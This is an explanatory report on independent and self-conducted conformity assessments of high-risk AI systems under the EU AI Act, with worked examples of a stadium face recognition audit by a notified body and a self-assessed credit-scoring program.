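# Independent audits of high-risk AI systems before they go on the market

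## Who checks a high-risk AI system, and when

Some AI systems can injure people, and others can cause them to lose or be denied a job, a loan or a visa. Several laws therefore require evidence about such a system before anyone sells or uses it. That evidence can come from the organisation that built the system, the organisation that will use it, or an auditor independent of both.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the main example. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes it as the world's first comprehensive law on AI. The overview says older law fell short because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether, for example, a rejected job applicant was unfairly disadvantaged. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places few or no requirements on most AI systems.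 High-risk AI systems fall between these two groups and must meet a set of requirements before they reach the market. EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version, shows the resulting wording.

### Providers and deployers

Most duties under the Act fall on either the provider or the deployer of an AI system. The provider is the organisation that develops or commissions the system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. If a company writes software for marking school exams and sells it to schools, the company is the provider and each school is a deployer.

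"Placing on the market" means making a system available in the EU for the first time. If a school authority built the marking software for itself, its first use would trigger the same duties even without a sale, and the authority would be both provider and deployer. A customer can also become a provider. Under Article 25, a firm that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants takes on all the provider's duties, as does a firm that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system.

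### Two routes to high-risk status

One kind of high-risk AI system is a product that certain EU product safety laws regulate, or a safety component of such a product, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The laws cover products such as medical devices, lifts, toys and pressure equipment. A safety component is a part that is meant to prevent or reduce danger, or whose failure would create it. An AI system that keeps lift doors from closing on a passenger would fit the definition. The Omnibus excluded systems that serve only convenience or performance, such as one that only shortens the wait for a lift, unless their failure would endanger someone.

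The Omnibus also ended the Act's direct application to machinery, including industrial robots. Instead, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's official text, directs the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules. Cars, aircraft and trains already had a similar arrangement.

An AI system can also count as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics (such as recognising faces at a distance), critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The list is based on purpose rather than technology, so it includes models that score a person's creditworthiness but not models that look for financial fraud, even if the two work in much the same way.

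The provider of a listed AI system makes the first check, on whether the high-risk rules apply at all, and no outsider has to review its decision beforehand. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. A system that profiles people can never be exempt. A provider that uses the exemption writes down its reasons, registers the system and shows the reasons to an authority that asks for them. The Commission was to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but by June it had released only a draft, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing.

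### Who looks, and at what

A maker that checks its own AI system has the great advantage of access to the training data, the code and the failed experiments, but it also wants to sell the system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not regard companies' internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies run them in different ways and rarely publish the results. The paper defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation. Taken strictly, that definition excludes a maker's check of its own product.

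A customer knows things that the maker does not. For example, a customer buying an exam-marking system knows which pupils will sit the exam and whether a teacher will have time to check a doubtful mark. But customers usually have little access to the system's inner workings. A third-party auditor has no stake in selling or using the system, but it depends on the maker for information and may also depend on it for business.

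What the checker examines matters just as much. An auditor of the exam-marking software might audit the procedures of the company that makes it, checking whether staff are required to test each new version and whether they do. It might read the company's file on the product and judge whether the recorded tests support the claims. Or it might run the software on essays of its own choosing and compare the marks with those of experienced teachers.

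Calling a system "audited" could mean that someone reviewed the company's procedures, reviewed the file on that system, or ran the software, and these provide very different evidence. A company with exemplary procedures can still ship a poor product. If the software assesses essays, its file can be in good order even though the essays used came from an unrepresentative group of schools. Running the software is the most direct way to find an error that the company never noticed, but it reveals only the errors that the chosen essays provoke. Where the AI Act requires an outside auditor in a listed area, under Article 43 that auditor examines the provider's quality management system (its written policies and procedures for developing, testing, changing and monitoring its systems) and the technical documentation for the particular system.

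### The order of the steps

The Act's checks run from early design to years of use.

| Step | Who carries it out | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Provider | What harm could the system do, and is the remaining risk acceptable? |
| Technical documentation | Provider | How did the provider design, train and test the system? |
| Conformity assessment | Provider or outside auditor, depending on the system | Does the system meet the legal requirements? |
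| Declaration and CE marking | Provider | Who takes responsibility for saying that it does? |
| Registration | Provider, and deployers that are public bodies | Which listed systems are on the market, and which public bodies use them? |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Certain deployers | Whom could this particular use harm, and what will the deployer do about it? |
| Monitoring in use | Provider, deployer and public authorities | Does the system work in practice as the provider expected? |

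Risk management starts first and has no formal end. Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them under both normal use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and revisit the analysis when data arrive from actual use. The provider must also test the system before sale against measures and thresholds fixed in advance. For the exam software, the provider might decide how often the program may differ from human markers by more than one grade, then test whether it stays within that limit. The Act sets no such limit. It requires only that the remaining risk be judged "acceptable", and at this stage the provider makes that judgment. Article 9 also covers only those risks that design, development or better technical information can reasonably reduce, so a school's plan to dismiss teachers based on the marks may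 fall outside the provider's analysis.

The conformity assessment then checks the system against the legal requirements. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025), a guide for companies, lists seven: risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy together with robustness and cybersecurity.

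Who checks a high-risk AI system depends on its type. A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose, checks biometric systems unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards and chooses to assess itself. In the other seven listed areas, the provider alone does the check, under a procedure called internal control. Regulated products follow the procedure in their own safety law. Article 43(2) assigns hiring, education and welfare systems to internal control, although Verma and colleagues write that notified bodies evaluate them too. Exam-marking software can therefore lawfully reach schools without any outsider having examined it.

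Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and takes legal responsibility for it. The provider then applies the CE marking, which also appears on toys and phone chargers. The marking is the provider's own statement, not an approval from an authority. If a notified body carried out the assessment, its identification number follows the letters. On a system from one of the listed areas, a CE marking with no number means that the provider assessed the system itself.

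Most listed systems are registered in an EU database. Entries for police and migration uses are in a section closed to the public, and systems for critical infrastructure are listed in national registers. A public authority must not use a system that it finds is unregistered.

Only some deployers have to check a high-risk system before they first use it. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, from private companies that provide public services, and from users of credit-scoring systems and of systems that price life and health insurance. An ordinary company that buys a CV-sorting tool does not have to do one. The deployer sends its results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale, but Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for approval before using the system.

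Once the system is in use, the evidence comes from real pupils or patients instead of test data. Deployers must monitor how the system operates, keep its logs for at least six months, and, if they have reason to think the system is dangerous, suspend its use and report it. Providers must collect this evidence and act on it. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, however, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. It is unclear how much an auditor can know about such changes in advance.

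### A design from product safety

Serban and colleagues note that the Commission first conceived the AI Act as product safety legislation, and that conformity assessments already feature in EU laws on machinery and diagnostic devices. These laws share a template, the New Legislative Framework, under which legislators write broad requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. Manufacturers assess many products themselves, private bodies certify riskier ones, and public authorities check goods on sale and can order dangerous ones off the market.

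These checks depend a good deal on standards. According to the Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, it requests a harmonised standard from one of the recognised European standards organisations, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows the cited standard then has a presumption of conformity. The Commission calls such manufacturers "automatically deemed compliant", which is a little strong. The law firm CMS explains that authorities can still ask questions and rebut the presumption, although the burden of proof has shifted in the company's favour.

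The template was developed for physical hazards and may not suit rights as well. An engineer can specify the load that a lift cable must bear, but there is no equally settled figure for how far an exam-marking system's error rate may differ between native speakers and other pupils. The Act's drafters seem to have anticipated this problem, since Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own specifications when, among other grounds, the standards don't adequately address fundamental rights and no suitable standard is expected.

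The template has two checks on auditors, accreditation and notification. Accreditation is a formal confirmation, usually from a national accreditation body, that an auditing or testing organisation is competent. It is not an approval of any particular AI system. Notification is the legal step that lets the organisation act as an auditor. The organisation applies to its country's notifying authority, which examines its competence and independence. It may not design, market or use high-risk AI systems, or sell advice that would compromise its judgement. If satisfied, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the organisation holds an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other documents. Accreditation can therefore speed up notification but is not required for it. A notification covers only stated types of AI system,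 and the authority can later restrict or withdraw it.

### The timetable

The high-risk rules do not yet apply. Under the original Act, they would have begun on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In the Omnibus's recitals, the European Union attributes the delay to standards, national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements not being in place on time.

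The standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research note of October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, EN 18286, appeared only in July 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. The European Parliament lists the rest as still in development. EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning a provider's procedures. In October 2026 there was still no harmonised standard under the Act for judging whether a system's data and the accuracy of its results are good enough.

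The delays in standards and in setting up notifying authorities make each other worse. Without standards to follow, a provider of a biometric system cannot assess itself and must go to a notified body, which a notifying authority must first designate. The rules for designation have applied since 2 August 2025, but they are of little use in a country that has not set up its authority.

The new dates also determine which systems can avoid assessment. Under the European Union's recitals, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the rules begin can keep selling units without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. A company that first sold a CV-sorting program in November 2027 could keep selling it to new employers for years without a conformity assessment, unless it significantly changed the design.

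## A face recognition system examined by a notified body

Suppose a company makes face recognition software for football stadiums. Cameras at the gates photograph each spectator, and the software compares the face with photographs of 500 people the club has banned. If it finds a likely match, it alerts a steward. The company wants to sell the system to clubs across the EU. Unlike the maker of the exam-marking software, it may need an outside auditor first. The rules apply only from 2 December 2027, so this example follows the law as written rather than a real audit.

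The AI Act calls such a system a remote biometric identification system. It identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Annex III excludes verification, a one-to-one check such as unlocking a phone with one's own face. It includes systems that infer emotions from biometric data and systems that sort people by sensitive traits. Data protection law and national law determine whether a club may film its spectators, so a certificate for the stadium system would not settle that question.

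### When an outside audit is compulsory

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), explains Article 43(1) in a guide for providers. A company that has applied the harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can write as a substitute, may either assess its biometric system itself or go to a notified body. It must go to a notified body if neither standards nor common specifications exist, if it has applied a standard only in part or not at all, or if it has not applied common specifications that do exist. It must also do so if the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, but only for the restricted part.

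Most of the harmonised standards are still unfinished. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the drafts on risk management, accuracy, data quality and bias had not reached public enquiry, when outsiders can comment, though the standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year. If the rules began today, with the standards unfinished, the stadium company would have to hire a notified body.

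That obligation could disappear before it is ever applied. Once the standards are complete, a company that follows all of them can assess its own face recognition system, even though the system is no less dangerous. One argument for this is that a good standard would specify how to measure false matches and on whom, which leaves a company less room to overstate its system's accuracy and gives an authority something definite to check later. But an outside auditor can sometimes stop a company from misreporting its results, which a standard cannot do.

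The outside audit follows Annex VII of the Act. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) of Germany's national accreditation body compare this audit to Module H1, an older EU procedure in which an outside body approves a manufacturer's quality system and examines the product's design. They found that the EU's product safety laws rarely offer this module, though the laws on lifts and cableways do.

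### The company's procedures

The company picks a notified body in any member state and submits two applications, one for its quality management system and one for the stadium system's technical documentation. The first application must list every AI system the company develops under the same procedures and include the technical documentation for each. With each application, the company declares in writing that it has not submitted the same one to another notified body, so it cannot apply to several and choose the most favourable decision. Read literally, the declaration also prevents the company from taking an unchanged application elsewhere after a refusal. Under Article 45, notified bodies must in any case tell one another about refusals.

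The auditor judges the procedures against Article 17, which has 13 items by AESIA's count. These include design control, data management, incident reporting, a record of who is responsible for what, and testing before, during and after development. An auditor might pick one past software update and ask for records showing who requested the change, which tests staff ran, who read the results, and what they did about any bad ones.

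The company might have a rule that no update may produce more false matches than the version before. Auditors could find that staff skipped the comparison in March. But if staff ran every comparison on sharp, well-lit portraits that look nothing like images taken at a stadium gate in the rain, the procedures could well pass.

The notified body sends the company its decision and the reasons for it. After approval, the company must report any planned change to its procedures or to the list of systems they cover, and the body decides whether the approval still holds or a reassessment is needed. The body's auditors have a right to enter the premises where the company designs, develops and tests its systems.

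### The file, the data and the model

The other application concerns the product. In the technical documentation, the company has to explain how the software works and how well it works, including its accuracy for the particular groups of people clubs will use it on. In the stadium system, a neural network converts each face into a list of numbers, so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists. The software raises an alert when the similarity between a spectator and a banned person passes a threshold. The company chooses that threshold and should explain its choice in the documentation.

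Small and medium-sized companies may submit a simplified file on a Commission form, which notified bodies must accept. The 2026 amendments extended this option to somewhat larger firms. The product must still meet the same requirements, so an auditor who receives a file with little detail has to find out more by asking.

Besides the file, the auditor gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant and only as far as its task requires, remotely if appropriate. The company uses training data to teach the network, validation data to tune it (to set the threshold, for instance), and testing data for a final measurement. The auditor can check whether the same people appear in both the training and the testing data. If they do, the test measures how well the network recognises faces it has already learned, and the results will look better than those a club will get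 at the gate.

Checking accuracy by ethnic group is harder because someone has to record the ethnicity of the people in the test, and EU data protection law restricts such records. Article 4a of the AI Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets a provider use them to look for bias only if other data, including artificial data, would not be adequate. It bars other parties from accessing the records, but Annex VII gives the auditor full access to the data sets, and the Act does not explain how to reconcile the two. The provider must also delete the records once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, so an auditor who returns two years later may have no records to re-examine.

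If the recorded tests leave doubts, the auditor can require the company to provide more evidence or run further tests. If the company's tests do not satisfy the auditor, it must directly carry out adequate tests, "as appropriate". If it finds the company's results convincing, it has no such duty and can certify the stadium system without running its own tests.

The auditor may see the trained model and its parameters (the numbers set during training) only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means, found them insufficient and submitted a reasoned request. The laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

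Nobody can read an error rate off those numbers, but an auditor that runs the model on its own computers can see every similarity score, and so how close innocent spectators came to the threshold. It can also repeat the test at other thresholds that a club might choose later. An auditor that can only submit photographs may learn only whether the software raised an alert.

### What a test can prove

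Suppose the notified body does run a test, filming 3,000 volunteers at a stadium gate, none of them on the banned list. The software checks each volunteer once against the whole list of 500, which counts as one comparison, and raises no false alerts.

Let *p* be the true rate of false matches, the chance that a spectator who is not on the list sets off an alert. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of making no errors in *n* comparisons is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, that is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a system that wrongly flags one spectator in a thousand would still complete this test without an error about one time in twenty, and a system with a higher rate would do so less often. In this sense, an error-free test shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than about 0.1%. As a shortcut, the upper limit after *n* comparisons without an error is roughly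 3/*n*.

On a match day with 50,000 spectators, a rate of 0.1% means about 50 false matches. The true number may be far lower, possibly zero, but the test has not shown that.

| Result of the test | Upper limit on the true rate (95% confidence) | False matches to expect among 50,000 spectators at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| None in 300 comparisons | 1% | about 500 |
| None in 3,000 | 0.1% | about 50 |
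| One in 3,000 | 0.16% | about 80 |
| None in 30,000 | 0.01% | about 5 |
| None in 150,000 | 0.002% | about 1 |

Fifty false alerts matter because banned people are rare. If five of them try to get in and the software spots four, 50 of the day's 54 alerts identify the wrong person. Article 14 forbids acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with an exception for some police and border uses. An auditor would want to know whether the stewards at a crowded gate can carry out both checks.

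The calculation depends heavily on the comparisons being independent. If the body films 300 volunteers ten times each, it has 3,000 comparisons but perhaps little more evidence than 300 independent ones would give, because a volunteer who resembles someone on the list will do so every time. In the worst case, the upper limit is 1%.

The definition of a comparison matters even more. A company might report the error rate for checking one face against one photograph. If that rate is 0.1%, a spectator checked against 500 photographs has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of setting off a false alert, again assuming independent errors. A stated false match rate of 0.1% could therefore describe a usable system if it is measured per spectator, or a hopeless one if it is measured per photograph.

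A company can also avoid false alerts by setting the threshold so high that the software hardly ever raises an alert. The auditor therefore has to measure misses at the same threshold, using volunteers whose photographs are on the list. Even if the software recognises all of 100 such volunteers, it could be missing up to 3% of banned people.

Measuring error rates for separate groups requires many more volunteers. If 150 of the 3,000 volunteers (5%) belong to an ethnic minority and none of them is falsely matched, the true rate for that group could still be about 2%, twenty times the upper limit for the whole sample. In a crowd of 50,000 with the same share of the minority, a 2% rate would mean about 50 false matches among 2,500 people. To bring the group's upper limit down to 0.1%, the notified body needs 3,000 volunteers from that group. If it recruited at random from the crowd, it would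 have to film about 60,000 people.

Testing eight groups, such as men and women in each of four ethnic groups, takes 24,000 volunteers for 95% confidence in each group's limit separately. Being 95% confident that all eight limits hold at once takes about 5,100 volunteers per group, or 41,000 in all, under a standard correction.

Showing that the software treats two groups differently can take even more people. If the true rates of false matches are 0.1% and 0.2%, a test with 3,000 people from each group would produce about three false matches in one and six in the other, a gap that could easily be due to chance. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the body would need to test roughly 23,500 people per group.

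All these figures depend on the volunteers, cameras, lighting and list resembling those at the clubs that buy the system. Doubling the list to 1,000 names would roughly double the false matches. The AI Act sets no maximum error rate or minimum sample size. Until a standard does, the company proposes both, and the notified body decides whether they are good enough.

### Certificate, refusal and surveillance

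If the system passes, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which gives the body's conclusions and any conditions on the certificate's validity. A condition would be the natural place to record that the tests covered lists of no more than 500 people. The EU database of high-risk systems holds a copy of the certificate. Annex VII does not require anyone to publish the test results, so a club that wanted them would have to ask the company.

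If the system fails, the body refuses the certificate and gives detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the company must retrain the system before applying again, and the refusal must explain what was wrong with the data. Article 44 requires an appeal procedure against a notified body's decisions, including decisions to issue a certificate. It does not specify who hears the appeal, or whether anyone besides the company, such as a supporters' association, may bring one.

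A certificate for a system in one of the listed areas lasts at most four years. The company can ask for extensions of up to four years, each based on a reassessment. While the certificate is valid, the notified body periodically audits the company's procedures, sends it a report, and may test the system again. Annex VII does not set an interval for these audits, but AESIA notes that notified bodies for medical devices audit every year and also make unannounced visits.

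The company must report any change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. If the body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it suspends, restricts or withdraws the certificate, unless the company fixes the problem by a deadline.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

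The stadium company chooses and pays its notified body. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for leaving assessments to private bodies under contract to the providers they assess. A body known for refusals could lose customers to a faster one. Smaller companies also pay the body that assesses them, though their fees are lower.

If the company designs the system for the police, or for immigration or asylum authorities, it cannot choose its auditor, because the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For these uses, that is a data protection authority or one with comparable independence. For the EU's own institutions, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor. This removes the commercial tie between company and auditor, but the authority that certified a system will later have to supervise it, and might then have to admit its own mistake. The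 rule applies only within the Annex VII procedure, so once complete standards exist, a company that follows them can assess even a police system itself.

The 2026 amendments added another arrangement in Article 75(1e). It covers systems built on a general-purpose AI model, such as the models behind chatbots, if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. It also covers systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Several uses are exempt, including regulated products and critical infrastructure.

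If a company sold a stadium system built on its own large model, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, would be responsible for the outside assessment. The Commission would assign the work to a notified body acting on its behalf, and could immediately take it away from a body that did it badly. The company would still pay the notified body directly but would no longer choose it. The rules leave open how the Commission will choose.

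### Independence and competence

Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the company it assesses, of that company's competitors, and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and the staff who carry out assessments may not develop or market high-risk systems, or do consultancy that conflicts with their independent judgement. The body must also have confidentiality procedures, and liability insurance unless its member state takes on the liability. It can accept a fee from the company it assesses without breaking any of these rules.

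The article requires the body to have, at all times, enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant types of AI system, of data and computing, and of the Act's requirements. The body may subcontract work if the provider agrees, so a certifier without a face recognition laboratory could hire one, but its own staff must know enough to judge the laboratory's work. These requirements are general, with no minimum number of staff and no examination for them.

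The association of Europe's accreditation bodies recommends accrediting those who carry out Annex VII assessments under EN ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for organisations that certify products. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the association reasons that Annex VII involves more than an audit of procedures, so the standard for management-system auditors would fit less well. The recommendation is not binding. Because the standard is written for certifiers of all kinds of products, an accreditation body still has to decide for itself what counts as expertise in face recognition.

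### Designation, and how many bodies there are

An accredited organisation still needs a notifying authority to designate it. Article 28 bars that authority from selling assessments or advice, and the officials who decide on a designation must not have assessed the applicant.

Since the 2026 amendments, bodies applying for designation have to specify which types of AI system they want to assess, using codes in a new Annex XIV. In Osborne Clarke's version of the text, the code for remote biometric identification is AIB 0201. Separate codes cover technologies, including AIH 0204 for systems that process images and video. A body that wanted to examine the stadium system would presumably apply for both codes. A body designated only for emotion recognition, AIB 0203, could not certify it.

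The amendments also introduced a single application and a unified assessment for organisations that seek designation under both the AI Act and a product safety law, if the product law allows it. An auditor that only wants to examine face recognition still goes through the ordinary procedure.

Countries had until 2 August 2025 to set up an authority that could receive an application, but many were slow to do so. By 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's overview of national authorities, nine of the 27 member states had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. Another twelve were partway there, with a draft law, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had designated neither. Germany was among the twelve. Its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, already designates auditors of radio equipment and, according to its *Notification*,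 will do the same for AI in such equipment, but in June the law to give it the wider role had not yet passed.

Two large certification companies have reached the accreditation stage. DEKRA (2026) announced in March that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for all three types of biometric system, and called itself the first under the Act. Two weeks later BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from the same council. DEKRA's announcement overstates its position by describing the company as "authorized to conduct conformity assessment", since only a designated body may carry out the Annex VII procedure. Neither company mentioned a designation, and BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments*, an undated page for customers, describes BSI only as an accredited certification body. In June the Netherlands still had only a draft law on its notifying authorities.

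There was probably no notified body for biometric AI in early 2026, because the first accreditation came only in March and designation without accreditation takes longer. Any later designation will appear in NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies, which is a better guide to the current number than the companies' press releases.

Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, thinks designations under the AI Act might not begin until early 2027, because the EU and the member states must adopt implementing rules first. Its members have an interest in getting more time. But if designations for biometric systems start equally late, auditors will have less than a year to get designated and complete their first assessments before 2 December 2027.

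## A credit-scoring system that its provider assesses itself

The shortage of notified bodies does not affect a company that sells credit-scoring software. Such software is high-risk and, because it profiles people, can never be exempt. But it falls under internal control, so the company assesses the software itself and signs the declaration before it starts selling.

The company and figures in this example are invented. The company has 40 employees and sells banks a program that estimates how likely a personal loan applicant is to default (fail to repay) within a year. It trained the program on 200,000 past loans from three banks. Each customer bank chooses a cut-off and refuses applicants whose estimated risk is above it. If a bank built its own program of this kind, the bank would be the provider, and Article 17 would let it meet most of its quality management duties by following the internal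 governance rules in banking law.

### One risk from start to finish

Under Article 9, the company begins by listing foreseeable risks. One risk concerns people who recently moved to the country and have no local credit history. An engineer notices that the program stores a missing history as zero, the same value it gives someone who has never paid back a loan. The program may therefore turn away people who would have repaid. Since most recent arrivals are foreign, this could amount to indirect ethnic discrimination.

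The company then estimates how often this happens, using records that it kept out of the training data. These include 2,000 recent arrivals who received loans, of whom 1,800 repaid. At a typical cut-off, the program would have refused 540 of those 1,800, or 30%, compared with 12% of long-term residents who repaid.

Before changing anything, the company decides that the rate for recent arrivals may be at most five percentage points above the rate for long-term residents, which puts the limit at 17%. The Act does not set this limit, so the company chooses it.

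Under Article 9(5), the company must first remove or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for whatever it cannot remove, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The engineers mark missing histories as missing, add records of rent and salary payments, and retrain the program. Refusals fall to 18%, still one point over the limit. So the company adds a control in which a loan officer at the bank reviews every refusal of an applicant without a local history. In a trial on the same old cases, officers who did not know the outcomes reversed half of the wrong refusals.

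| Stage | Reliable recent arrivals refused | Expected number a year, if 3,600 apply |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 540 of 1,800 (30%) | about 1,080 |
| After retraining | 324 of 1,800 (18%) | about 650 |
| After review by loan officers | 162 of 1,800 (9%) | about 320 |

The last row is the residual risk. The company judges it acceptable, writes down why, and moves to the next entry on its list.

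An outsider might be less satisfied. The 9% depends on loan officers whom the company does not employ. If a busy bank's officers confirm every refusal, the rate goes back to 18% and the program fails the company's own test. The 2,000 people in the sample also all received loans, so they had already passed some bank's screening. Nobody knows how many of the applicants the banks turned away would have repaid, and the program may well treat those people worse. A bank could find out by lending to a small random sample of applicants whom the program would refuse, but that costs money. The engineers also developed their fix using the same 1,800 people on whom they measured it, so the improvement may be partly an accident of that sample. They could check how much of it is real by measuring it again on a fresh sample.

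### Data, accuracy and robustness

Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The company must record where the data came from, why they were originally collected, how staff cleaned and labelled them, and which gaps remain.

How the company labels past borrowers can change who gets a loan. If it counts anyone 90 days late as a defaulter, it puts a borrower who fell behind during a long strike and later paid in the same class as one who never paid. If its records include months when banks granted payment holidays, some people who could not pay will appear reliable. Article 10 also addresses feedback, where a system's output shapes its later input. A person refused a loan leaves no repayment record, so the data for the next version of the program will not show that a refusal was mistaken.

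Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the company has to say how it measured accuracy. The share of correct predictions is nearly useless here, because if 5% of borrowers default, a program that approves everyone is right 95% of the time. Two other measures are more informative. One is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. The other is calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual default rates. Among people to whom the program assigns a 5% risk, about 5% should default.

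The bank chooses the cut-off, so neither measure determines who gets a loan. Suppose a bank earns €400 when a customer repays a loan and loses €5,000 when a customer defaults. If *p* is the risk of default, lending is profitable when 400 × (1 − *p*) is more than 5,000 × *p*, so the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 400/5,400, or 7.4%. This calculation leaves out the harm a refusal does to the applicant. A more cautious bank with a cut-off of 5% would refuse more people who would have repaid, including recent arrivals, and the percentages in the company's table would no longer hold.

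Robustness means that the program keeps working when conditions are worse than in the laboratory. The company can feed it applications with missing fields, or with a monthly salary typed in as a yearly one, and check whether it raises a warning or just produces a score. The company can also test the program on loans from a year when interest rates jumped. Article 15 also covers deliberate attacks. For example, a loan broker who works out that regular salary payments raise a score could move money between accounts to imitate them.

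### The file and the three verifications

All of this goes into the technical documentation, which must be complete before the first sale. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents: a description of the system and how the company developed it, the data, the tests and their results, the reasons for choosing the performance measures, the risk management system, the standards applied, and a plan for monitoring the system in use. The company keeps the file for ten years after it places the system on the market.

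The conformity assessment itself is short. Annex VI consists of three verifications:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the legal requirements, such as those on risk, data and accuracy.
3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the system, and the way it will monitor it after sale, are consistent with the documentation.

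The third can also catch a limit that was changed to suit the test results. Suppose the documentation gives the limit for recent arrivals as five percentage points and says it was set on 3 March, before the tests. If the company's records show that the limit was three points until 20 March, when the first results came in, someone raised it to suit those results. A diligent employee who compared the documentation with the records would find out.

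Annex VI does not require that employee to be independent of the development team, so the engineer who wrote the program could carry out all three verifications. The annex also does not require a report to an authority or any test beyond those already in the file. Larger companies may well choose to use a separate compliance department.

The company then draws up the declaration of conformity. Annex V requires the declaration to list the standards the company relied on and give the name and function of the person who signs it. Because the program processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the program complies with EU data protection law.

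### What the bank receives

The bank gets instructions for use, whose contents Article 13 prescribes, but not the technical documentation. The instructions have to explain what the program is for (personal loans, say, and not mortgages or the vetting of tenants), how accurate it is, how it performs for particular groups where appropriate, what data it needs, how to interpret a score, how to collect the logs, and what human oversight it requires. Here they should give the cut-offs that the company tested and explain the review by loan officers, including the 18% rate without that review.

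From then on, Article 26 requires the bank to follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the program, and ensure the quality of any input data it controls. The bank must also tell applicants that it uses such a system. If it refuses an applicant based on the score, the applicant can ask it to explain the program's role in the decision, which it can hardly do without good instructions. The bank must also carry out its own fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the program.

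The company remains responsible for the design, the risk analysis, the technical file, monitoring and any correction. It must report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If officers at one bank reverse 2% of wrong refusals instead of half, the company needs to know, but only the bank has the figures. The company's monitoring plan therefore depends on a contract that requires customers to send it the data. The national financial supervisor, which is already familiar with credit scoring, will normally police the bank's use of the program.

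### How a harmonised standard comes about

Words such as "appropriate", "acceptable" and "sufficiently representative" leave a lot to the company's judgement. Harmonised standards are meant to reduce this discretion. Unlike the stadium company, the credit-scoring company may assess itself even if no standards exist. If the standards are still unfinished in December 2027, it will assess itself with no auditor and, for most of the requirements, no standard.

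The Commission sent its request to two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, in 2023 and replaced it with an amended version in 2025. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, experts from industry, society and academia apply to join through their national standards bodies. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials take part as observers but neither vote nor write the text.

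After the public enquiry on a finished draft, the national members normally hold a formal vote. In October 2025, to make up for delays, CEN and CENELEC allowed drafts to skip that vote if the enquiry goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, under this faster route, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, so a real flaw that a consumer group points out could still appear in the version published first.

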